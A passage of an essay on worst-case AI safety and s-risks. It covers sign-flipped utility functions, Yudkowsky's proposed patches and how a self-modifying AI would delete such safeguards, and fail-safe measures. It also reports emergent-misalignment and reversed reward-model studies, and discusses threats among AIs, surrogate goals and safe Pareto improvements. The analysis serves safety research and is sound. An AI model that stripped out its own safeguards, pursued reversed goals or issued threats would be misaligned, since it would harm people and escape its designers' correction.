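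Most of the argument was about good futures. John said he gave s-risks low priority because he expected our descendants to spend very little of their energy on causing suffering, whether by accident or on purpose. He was less confident about the extremes, since maximising pleasure did not seem especially wonderful to him but maximising suffering seemed terrible. *Beyond Existential Risk*, in 2026, also focused mostly on good futures, so someone convinced by either discussion that survival isn't enough would still have to decide whether to work on preventing the worst futures or achieving the best ones.

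### Whether downside-focused people should welcome survival

Some of the disagreement about survival is over how a civilisation that hates suffering would affect the rest of the universe. It might use its influence to prevent suffering elsewhere, including by making deals with other civilisations. But it might also attract threats, because threatening to cause suffering is only useful against someone who cares about it.

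In the same online exchange, the participant who had guessed at the probability of s-risks argued that almost all of them arise because some civilisations hate suffering. If so, someone concerned only with suffering has no obvious reason to want another such civilisation. The participant guessed that a mature civilisation would still reduce suffering on balance, but that an immature one could provoke threats without having much power to prevent the harm.

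Another participant thought it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce suffering overall, and recommended keeping humanity alive until people understood ethics and decision theory much better. If survival then turned out to be a mistake, they argued, a well-designed AI could change or end our civilisation. The reply was that waiting makes sense for someone who is even moderately uncertain about morality, but not for someone fully committed to reducing suffering, by whose values an additional civilisation is bad on average.

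Waiting also helps only if a well-designed AI is in control when we have the answer. Otherwise, the extra time may only allow a worse power to take over. But someone unsure whether happiness can outweigh suffering would lose a great deal by giving up on survival now, and the argument about threats is far too speculative to justify that.

### Why people who disagree should cooperate

Suppose two donors have equal budgets. One thinks the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, so in thousandths of a good future he values A at 8 and C at 2. The other cares only about suffering. On her own scale, where the bad future counts as −1, she values A at −1 and C at 1. They could spend their money in three ways:

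| He funds | She funds | His gain | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An attempt to undo A | 0 | 0 |
| A | C | 10 | 0 |
| C | C | 4 | 2 |

The last row assumes that a second grant to C does as much good as the first. If he funds A, undoing it would gain her no more than funding C would, and he would lose 10. Trying to undo A would also mean trying to make everyone's death more likely, which would be monstrous in itself and would destroy any chance of working together. She can also help him without giving anything up by choosing C over B, since the two are worth the same to her.

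The writer on downside-focused views points out that people with the same values would be just as tempted to sabotage each other. Two people might both think that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but one expects the future to go well and the other has become pessimistic after reading new arguments. If they can't settle the disagreement, each has the same excuse to sabotage the other. A movement whose members acted on such excuses would soon achieve very little.

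Participants in the online exchange proposed a compromise. Everyone would spend some time on the easiest ways to reduce s-risks, and people focused on suffering would avoid actions that tend to make the world's destruction more likely. The compromise also weakens one motive for conflict. If only people with suffering-focused views work on s-risks, they have a strong reason to spread those views, which others may not want. Spreading them becomes less urgent if everyone does some of the work.

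The writer on downside-focused views recommends a portfolio for people who are completely unsure which kind of view is right. It would contain many projects that both sides value, and few that harm one side without giving the other a much greater benefit. The strongest candidates are AI strategy and AI safety with attention to the worst failures. Others are international cooperation, better decision-making in institutions and concern for non-human minds. People who lean towards upside-focused views, or who see exceptionally good opportunities to prevent pandemics or nuclear war, would include that work too. The movement could make up for any expected harm to downside-focused people by funding work on s-risks, as the philanthropist does when she funds C alongside A.

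The writer also suggests that people could agree to promote whatever values they would hold after long reflection, with each value weighted by how many people would end up holding it. They would then have less reason to compete over whose present values win. This would be hard to organise, because nobody knows what people would conclude, and some don't expect to change their minds. St Jules, for instance, was close to 100% confident that creating happy beings has no value for its own sake, and said he would sooner give up other moral intuitions than that one. Moral uncertainty gives someone this sure little reason to support both sides, but they can still gain from trading with people who disagree.

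## Measures aimed only at the worst outcomes

People who want a good future have reason to support AI alignment and international cooperation even if they never think about hells. A few other proposals do little or nothing to make a good future more likely. They are meant to ensure that if an advanced AI goes wrong, it leaves the universe empty or disappointing instead of full of suffering. Most of them resemble the philanthropist's action B, which replaces the bad future with an empty world.

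### One error away from hell

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the design of a general AI should be far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death, meaning that no small change would turn one into the other.

Suppose programmers wrote a function V that scores every possible outcome by human values, and built an AI to seek the highest score. An AI that pursued −V would be equally knowledgeable and skilled, but would seek the outcome people would rank last. The two programs might differ by a single minus sign, and Yudkowsky imagines a cosmic ray causing the change by flipping one bit of the computer's memory. The more accurately V captured what people care about, the worse the result of this error would be.

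One possible patch is to have the AI pursue U = V + W, where W is a huge penalty for something that doesn't matter, such as pieces of paper with a particular long number written on them. The table uses invented values to show what happens when an error reverses a sign:

| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | All of U reversed | Only V reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
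| Paperclips everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hell | −10 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Numbered paper everywhere | 0 | −20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

Suppose an AI's utility function, U, ranks flourishing highest and a universe full of numbered paper lowest. A working AI chooses flourishing, but if an error reverses all of U, the AI fills the universe with the paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. The paper's low score would also give anyone who wanted to threaten the AI a reason to threaten to make paper rather than to cause real harm.

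The last column shows an error that the patch doesn't cover. An AI might get V from a neural network trained on human ratings and W from fixed code. If an error reverses only V, hell gets the highest score. A participant in an online discussion who raised this problem suggested training the network itself to score the numbered paper below torture. But an error could still reverse only the part of the network that deals with pain.

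Yudkowsky rejects the patch for another reason. An AI that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, would remove W:

1. By the AI's own scoring, a universe full of numbered paper is the worst possible outcome.
2. Nobody would make that paper unless U penalised it. Only an error in this AI, or a threat against it, could bring the outcome about.
3. If the successor pursued V alone, that danger would disappear.
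4. The AI can therefore make its worst outcome less likely by deleting W.

Most goals don't undermine themselves in this way. An AI that values flourishing will expect less flourishing if its successor stops valuing it, so the AI has a reason to keep the goal.

A second patch penalizes an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe anyway. Deleting W wouldn't stop this event, so the AI has a reason to keep W and prevent the event. Yudkowsky adds that the penalty must be small enough that the AI spends only a little effort on prevention. But the penalty for a universe full of such events must be larger than the penalty for hell, or a reversed AI would choose hell. With the penalty of 20 in the table, cutting the chance of that universe by 0.05 percentage points is worth as much to the AI as raising the chance of flourishing by a full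 point. A worse hell requires a larger penalty, so the decoy may distract the AI more from its real work.

Another idea, credited to Stuart Armstrong, is to design the AI's goal so that flipping its overall sign doesn't change which outcome the AI pursues. Let V score outcomes from 0 (hell) to 1 (the best outcome), and let X be a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI's goal is to maximise X × V. If it works properly, it sets X to 1 and pursues the best outcome, for a total of 1. If an error makes it minimise X × V instead, it sets X to −1 and still pursues the best outcome, for a total of −1. Hell gives 0 in both cases, so the AI has no reason to pursue it. However, an error inside V could still make the AI pursue hell.

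### Leaving out fates worse than death

Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to give an early AI goals that don't refer to the worst outcomes at all. The AI would carry out particular tasks for its operators, without deciding how the whole future should go, and would avoid causing any large change they hadn't approved. It would avoid torturing people because nobody had approved it, without needing a goal that marks torture as worse than death. If an error reversed its goal, the AI might do enormous damage, but nothing in the goal would direct it towards torture.

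Something similar might work for an AI that learns from labeled examples. The labelers could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label, so that the AI never learned to rank one below the other.

This safeguard has drawbacks. An AI that can't distinguish hell from extinction can't choose the lesser evil if those are the only options left. The principle also counts against teaching an early AI all human values, which is the goal of many approaches to alignment, because any system with enough information to find the best outcome also has enough to find the worst. Telling the AI to work out human values for itself doesn't help, because it would end up with the same information.

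Yudkowsky's restriction could sacrifice much of what an upside-focused person wants, since an AI that doesn't know what people value can't build the best future for them. But it applies only to early systems. If those systems kept the world safe until people could build better ones, the restriction would only delay that future. It may be hard to apply to language models, because their training data contains plenty of material about torture. Developers can't easily keep that knowledge out, though they could avoid training a component to rank hell below death.

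### Near misses

A reversed sign is an extreme near miss, because the AI's goal is almost exactly right. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this example SignFlip and compares it with a milder one, MisconfiguredMinds. In the milder example, an AI tries to fill the universe with happy minds but creates minds with severe mental illnesses. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

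People make similar mistakes. In 2016, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff checked an email supposedly from Google. He meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and told a colleague that the campaign chairman should change his password immediately. Attackers then got into the chairman's account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

Near misses are a particular problem for people who want to reduce suffering. Tomasik supposes that, by default, the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is possible. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, whereas one whose goal is reversed would create as much suffering as possible. If the chance of reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI this goal increases expected suffering. The calculation is different for happiness, because if the future would contain little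 happiness by default, a reversed AI would have little to destroy, while a working one could create an enormous amount.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it. He suspects that concern for suffering does good among people who can research these problems, but is less sure that anyone should write it into an AI's goals.

The safest goal for an AI also depends on which error occurs. In SignFlip, the safest AI would value happiness and ignore suffering, because if its goal were reversed, it would only aim for a universe without happiness. In MisconfiguredMinds, the same AI would be dangerous because it would create as many minds as it could, while an AI that cared only about preventing suffering would have no reason to create any minds.

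Alignment research could therefore make near misses more likely before it makes them less likely. Without any research, an AI would probably pursue something unrelated to human values, so a near miss would hardly be possible, while perfect research would prevent any miss. The risk peaks somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and highest at some rate between them. More research reduces the risk only if the field has already passed the peak, and nobody knows whether it has.

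The curve leaves out every other source of suffering. An AI with slightly distorted human values might still avoid the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate people being tortured if it could learn something useful by doing so. Tomasik doesn't think near misses are obviously worse overall, but he thinks something like SignFlip could be terrible enough to make them the greater danger even if it were very unlikely.

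### Fail-safe measures

If near misses are a serious danger, it matters what alignment researchers work on as well as how much they do. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, points out that several things must go right to produce a utopia. The right people must build the first superintelligence, know which values to give it and how to do so, and protect it from many kinds of failure that are hard to foresee. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than getting all of this right. He calls a measure "fail-safe" if it reduces the suffering that an AI causes after people have failed to control it. His suggestions include:

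- solving first the problems that could lead to the worst near misses, so that later progress in alignment is less dangerous;
- concentrating safety work on whichever kind of AI would cause the most suffering if it escaped control;
- giving an AI a simpler backup goal, which takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests;
- testing early systems on "dummy goals", which are easy to program, difficult enough to measure progress, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly becomes superintelligent.

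One implication of the second suggestion, Gloor suspects, is that an AI with modest goals could cause more suffering than a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser gives up paperclips whenever it uses resources for anything else, so it has a reason to run as few simulations and worker programs as possible. An AI that wants only to protect a single paperclip, or to keep its own reward signal at the maximum, can use almost all the universe's resources for precautions, some of which might involve minds that suffer. A person worried about hells might choose her research based on this difference, even if both AIs would kill everyone.

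Some of these measures would be hard to put into practice. A backup goal helps only if the tests detect the failure, and Gloor acknowledges that people with different values would have to agree on the tests. Dummy goals may suit research laboratories, but they have little appeal for companies that train AI to do paid work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* takes up Gloor's proposal as an addition to alignment work, with measures that would limit the damage if alignment failed.

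### What has gone wrong in practice

A sign error has already reversed the goal of a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a model trained to write text that people would rate highly. A reward model trained on people's ratings scored the text, and a separate penalty kept the writing close to ordinary language. A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

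This is a real example of the problem Yudkowsky described. People had told the system what they liked least, and a bug made that its target. But it is an anecdote about a system that could only generate text. Many sign errors also just break a system. For instance, if the error had reversed a reward for trying new strategies, the model might have stopped learning.

Later experiments tested whether training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues named this effect "emergent misalignment" in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned (further trained) several language models on computer code with security flaws, and that the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code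 was secure or when the flawed code was presented as educational material.

Studies in 2026 confirmed emergent misalignment but found that it varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned their intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early prevented the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

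In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) ran the experiment closest to Yudkowsky's concern, using reward models. Developers use these models to train other models, so a reward model's role is similar to V's. Puri and Prakash started with a reward model that scored sound advice higher than harmful advice. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. They then tested it on 799 new pairs from eight fields.

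Before this training, the reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. Afterwards it did so in 86% to 97% of the pairs from the seven fields it hadn't trained on, which included law, sport and home safety. A control model trained on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better, scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs. The reversed models lost about five points on a standard test of reward models, so a developer who looked only at the overall score might not notice the problem.

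The effect was much weaker on open-ended questions. The model trained on medical pairs preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time, and the one trained on financial pairs 37%. For a question about being ruler of the world, the figures were 1% and 18%. If the training had reversed everything the model had learned, the preference for harm should have been strong everywhere.

The experiments make it more credible that a small error in training can turn a system's preferences against people across many subjects while leaving its abilities mostly intact. They provide much less evidence about hells. The models answered questions or compared two given answers, and nobody asked them to search for the worst possible outcome. Most of the harmful material was bad advice or flawed code, so preferring it doesn't imply preferring torture to death. Puri and Prakash reversed the labels on purpose, so their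 results don't measure how often developers would do it by accident.

### Threats

Even a perfectly aligned AI could be involved in a disaster if others can threaten it. It may know exactly which outcomes are bad and still not know how to respond to a threat, because giving in encourages more threats and refusing may lead someone to carry one out.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. By contrast, both sides can agree to a trade and consider the result an improvement. A future in which groups with different values bargain could therefore be very good or very bad, depending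 on whether they trade or make threats.

A threatener doesn't need many resources to do great damage. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats in the worst possible way and 99% on producing good things. If bads and goods count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, only 0.02 less than if all resources produced good things. If bads count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. If bads count k times as much as goods, the value falls to zero when executed threats take up 1/(1 + k) of all resources, which is also the break-even limit on the bad share q. That is about 9% if k is 10 and 1% if k is 100.

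The loss can also be large on views that limit how much goods can be worth and count bads separately. If those views put no limit on the bads, the loss can make the whole future worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is carried out.

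The argument shows how much harm a given share of resources could do, but it doesn't estimate how large the share would be. Carrying out a threat usually takes resources and brings the threatener no direct benefit. A threatener who could predict the target's response would threaten only targets who would give in. Threats that were carried out would then come mainly from mistakes or from attempts to build a reputation for following through. Both are possible among advanced AIs, especially if they commit themselves before they understand one another.

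A law against threats may not be enough. According to a footnote in Forethought's essay, legal systems already ban many kinds of extortion, but not every threat that would destroy a great deal of value. It may be very hard to draw the line objectively. If mistreating simulated animals were legal, for example, threatening to do so might be legal too. There is also little public research on threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely.

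### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann has proposed a way to make threats harmless even when they are carried out. The potential target adopts a surrogate goal, which is a new concern for something it didn't care about before, such as preserving a particular stack of blank paper. It must care enough to respond to a threat against the paper exactly as it would to a threat of mass suffering. A threatener can then get the same concessions by threatening the paper, and if negotiations fail, only the paper is destroyed.

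The table gives invented payoffs for one threat. The target's payoffs reflect its original values, on which the paper is worth nothing:

| What happens | Threatener | Target without a surrogate goal | Target with a surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives in | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| The target refuses and the threatener follows through | −1 | −10 | 0 |

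Suppose the target gives in to 70% of threats with or without the surrogate goal. The threatener expects to gain 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 from each threat either way. The target expects to lose 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 per threat without the surrogate goal and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 with it. It still loses resources to extortion, but no one suffers when it refuses.

This works only if the threatener believes that the target really cares about the paper. If the target refused every threat against the paper, the threatener would lose 1 each time and go back to threatening to cause suffering. An AI might be able to prove what it cares about by showing its code, but a person or government would find this much harder.

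The threatener also needs a reason to switch, because both threats are worth 1.1. The target could provide one by making the paper slightly easier to destroy than suffering is to cause. But this makes threats more profitable, so they may become more common. With these numbers, the target would still be better off unless threats became more than three times as common.

A surrogate goal may be more stable than the penalty W in Yudkowsky's first patch. An AI would delete W to remove its worst possible outcome. If it deleted a surrogate goal, threateners would target its other goals again, so it would expect to do no better. However, a surrogate goal does not protect against someone who wants to cause suffering for its own sake.

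### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if the people involved can rely on this without predicting how a conflict would have gone.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each send an AI to settle a dispute over territory. Each AI can claim the territory or yield, and if both claim it, they fight a terrible war. The first number in each pair is A's payoff:

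| | B claims | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A claims | −10, −10 | 4, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If the groups agree that both AIs will yield, each group gets 2, but this isn't safe for A, whose AI might otherwise have won the whole territory, worth 4. They could instead agree to replace the war with a harmless contest in which each group loses 1, and instruct their AIs to choose as if they still faced war. The other three results stay the same. Neither group is worse off, whatever the AIs would have done, and both are better off if the AIs would have gone to war.

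The agreement can backfire if the AIs respond to the milder penalty. In the standard solution to this kind of game, each AI claims just often enough to make the other indifferent between claiming and yielding. If both claiming means war, each AI claims with probability 1/6 and each group gets 1.67 on average. If both claiming means a contest and the AIs respond to this, they claim with probability 2/3 and the average falls to 0.67. If they follow the instruction to ignore the change, the average rises to 1.92. Each group therefore needs a way to check that the other's AI is ignoring it. Groups that expect a contest might also choose more aggressive AIs.

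Another difficulty is that the groups may have many safe improvements to choose from. In the contest, A could lose nothing and B lose 2, or the other way round. Both versions are better than war for both groups, but A prefers the first and B the second. They could fail to agree on which to adopt and be left with the original conflict.

### Would an expected-value maximiser do this anyway?

An expected-value maximiser would adopt any of these measures if its benefits outweighed its costs. Suppose a safeguard moves one in 10,000 of probability from hell to extinction. Its benefit is 0.0001k, where k is again the badness ratio. The safeguard may also make the AI less useful, which moves some probability from the good future to extinction:

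| Fall in the chance of a good future | The safeguard is worthwhile if k is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (always) |
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 |
| 1 percentage point | 100 |

Gloor says that fail-safe measures are positive, or at worst unobjectionable, on virtually all value systems. This is plausible for measures in the first row, such as checking code for sign errors, but less so for a rule against teaching early AIs all human values. That rule could belong in any row, so upside-focused and downside-focused people may disagree about it.

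Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect some of the safeguards to require little sacrifice. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, so designers can't avoid ordinary catastrophes by staying far from dangerous designs. They can only try to prevent errors, as engineers do when they keep a calculator from answering −34 instead of 34. To create a hell, though, an AI would have to single out particular very bad outcomes. He thinks few designs do that, so designers may be able to avoid them all. He considers this worth doing even if the probability of hell is already tiny, because the outcome would be so bad. This is an ordinary expected-value argument and doesn't require giving suffering extra weight.

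However, someone who follows Maxipok could easily miss these measures. Replacing a hellish future with extinction doesn't count as an improvement under Maxipok, so even a small drawback is enough to rule out a safeguard that does this. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements do better by this standard if they turn a ruinous conflict into a decent future, but people have to study threats before they will think of them.

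So far, much of this work has come from people whose main concern is suffering, including Gloor, Tomasik and Baumann. Moorhouse and MacAskill reached their conclusion about threats by considering a range of moral views, but they say they haven't studied the subject in depth, despite its importance. Yudkowsky, who worries mainly about extinction, has also arrived at such measures. Implementing them would require detailed knowledge of how advanced AI systems work, which alignment researchers are more likely to have than specialists in the ethics of suffering. Even researchers who expect alignment to fail could use that knowledge to make the failure less terrible.
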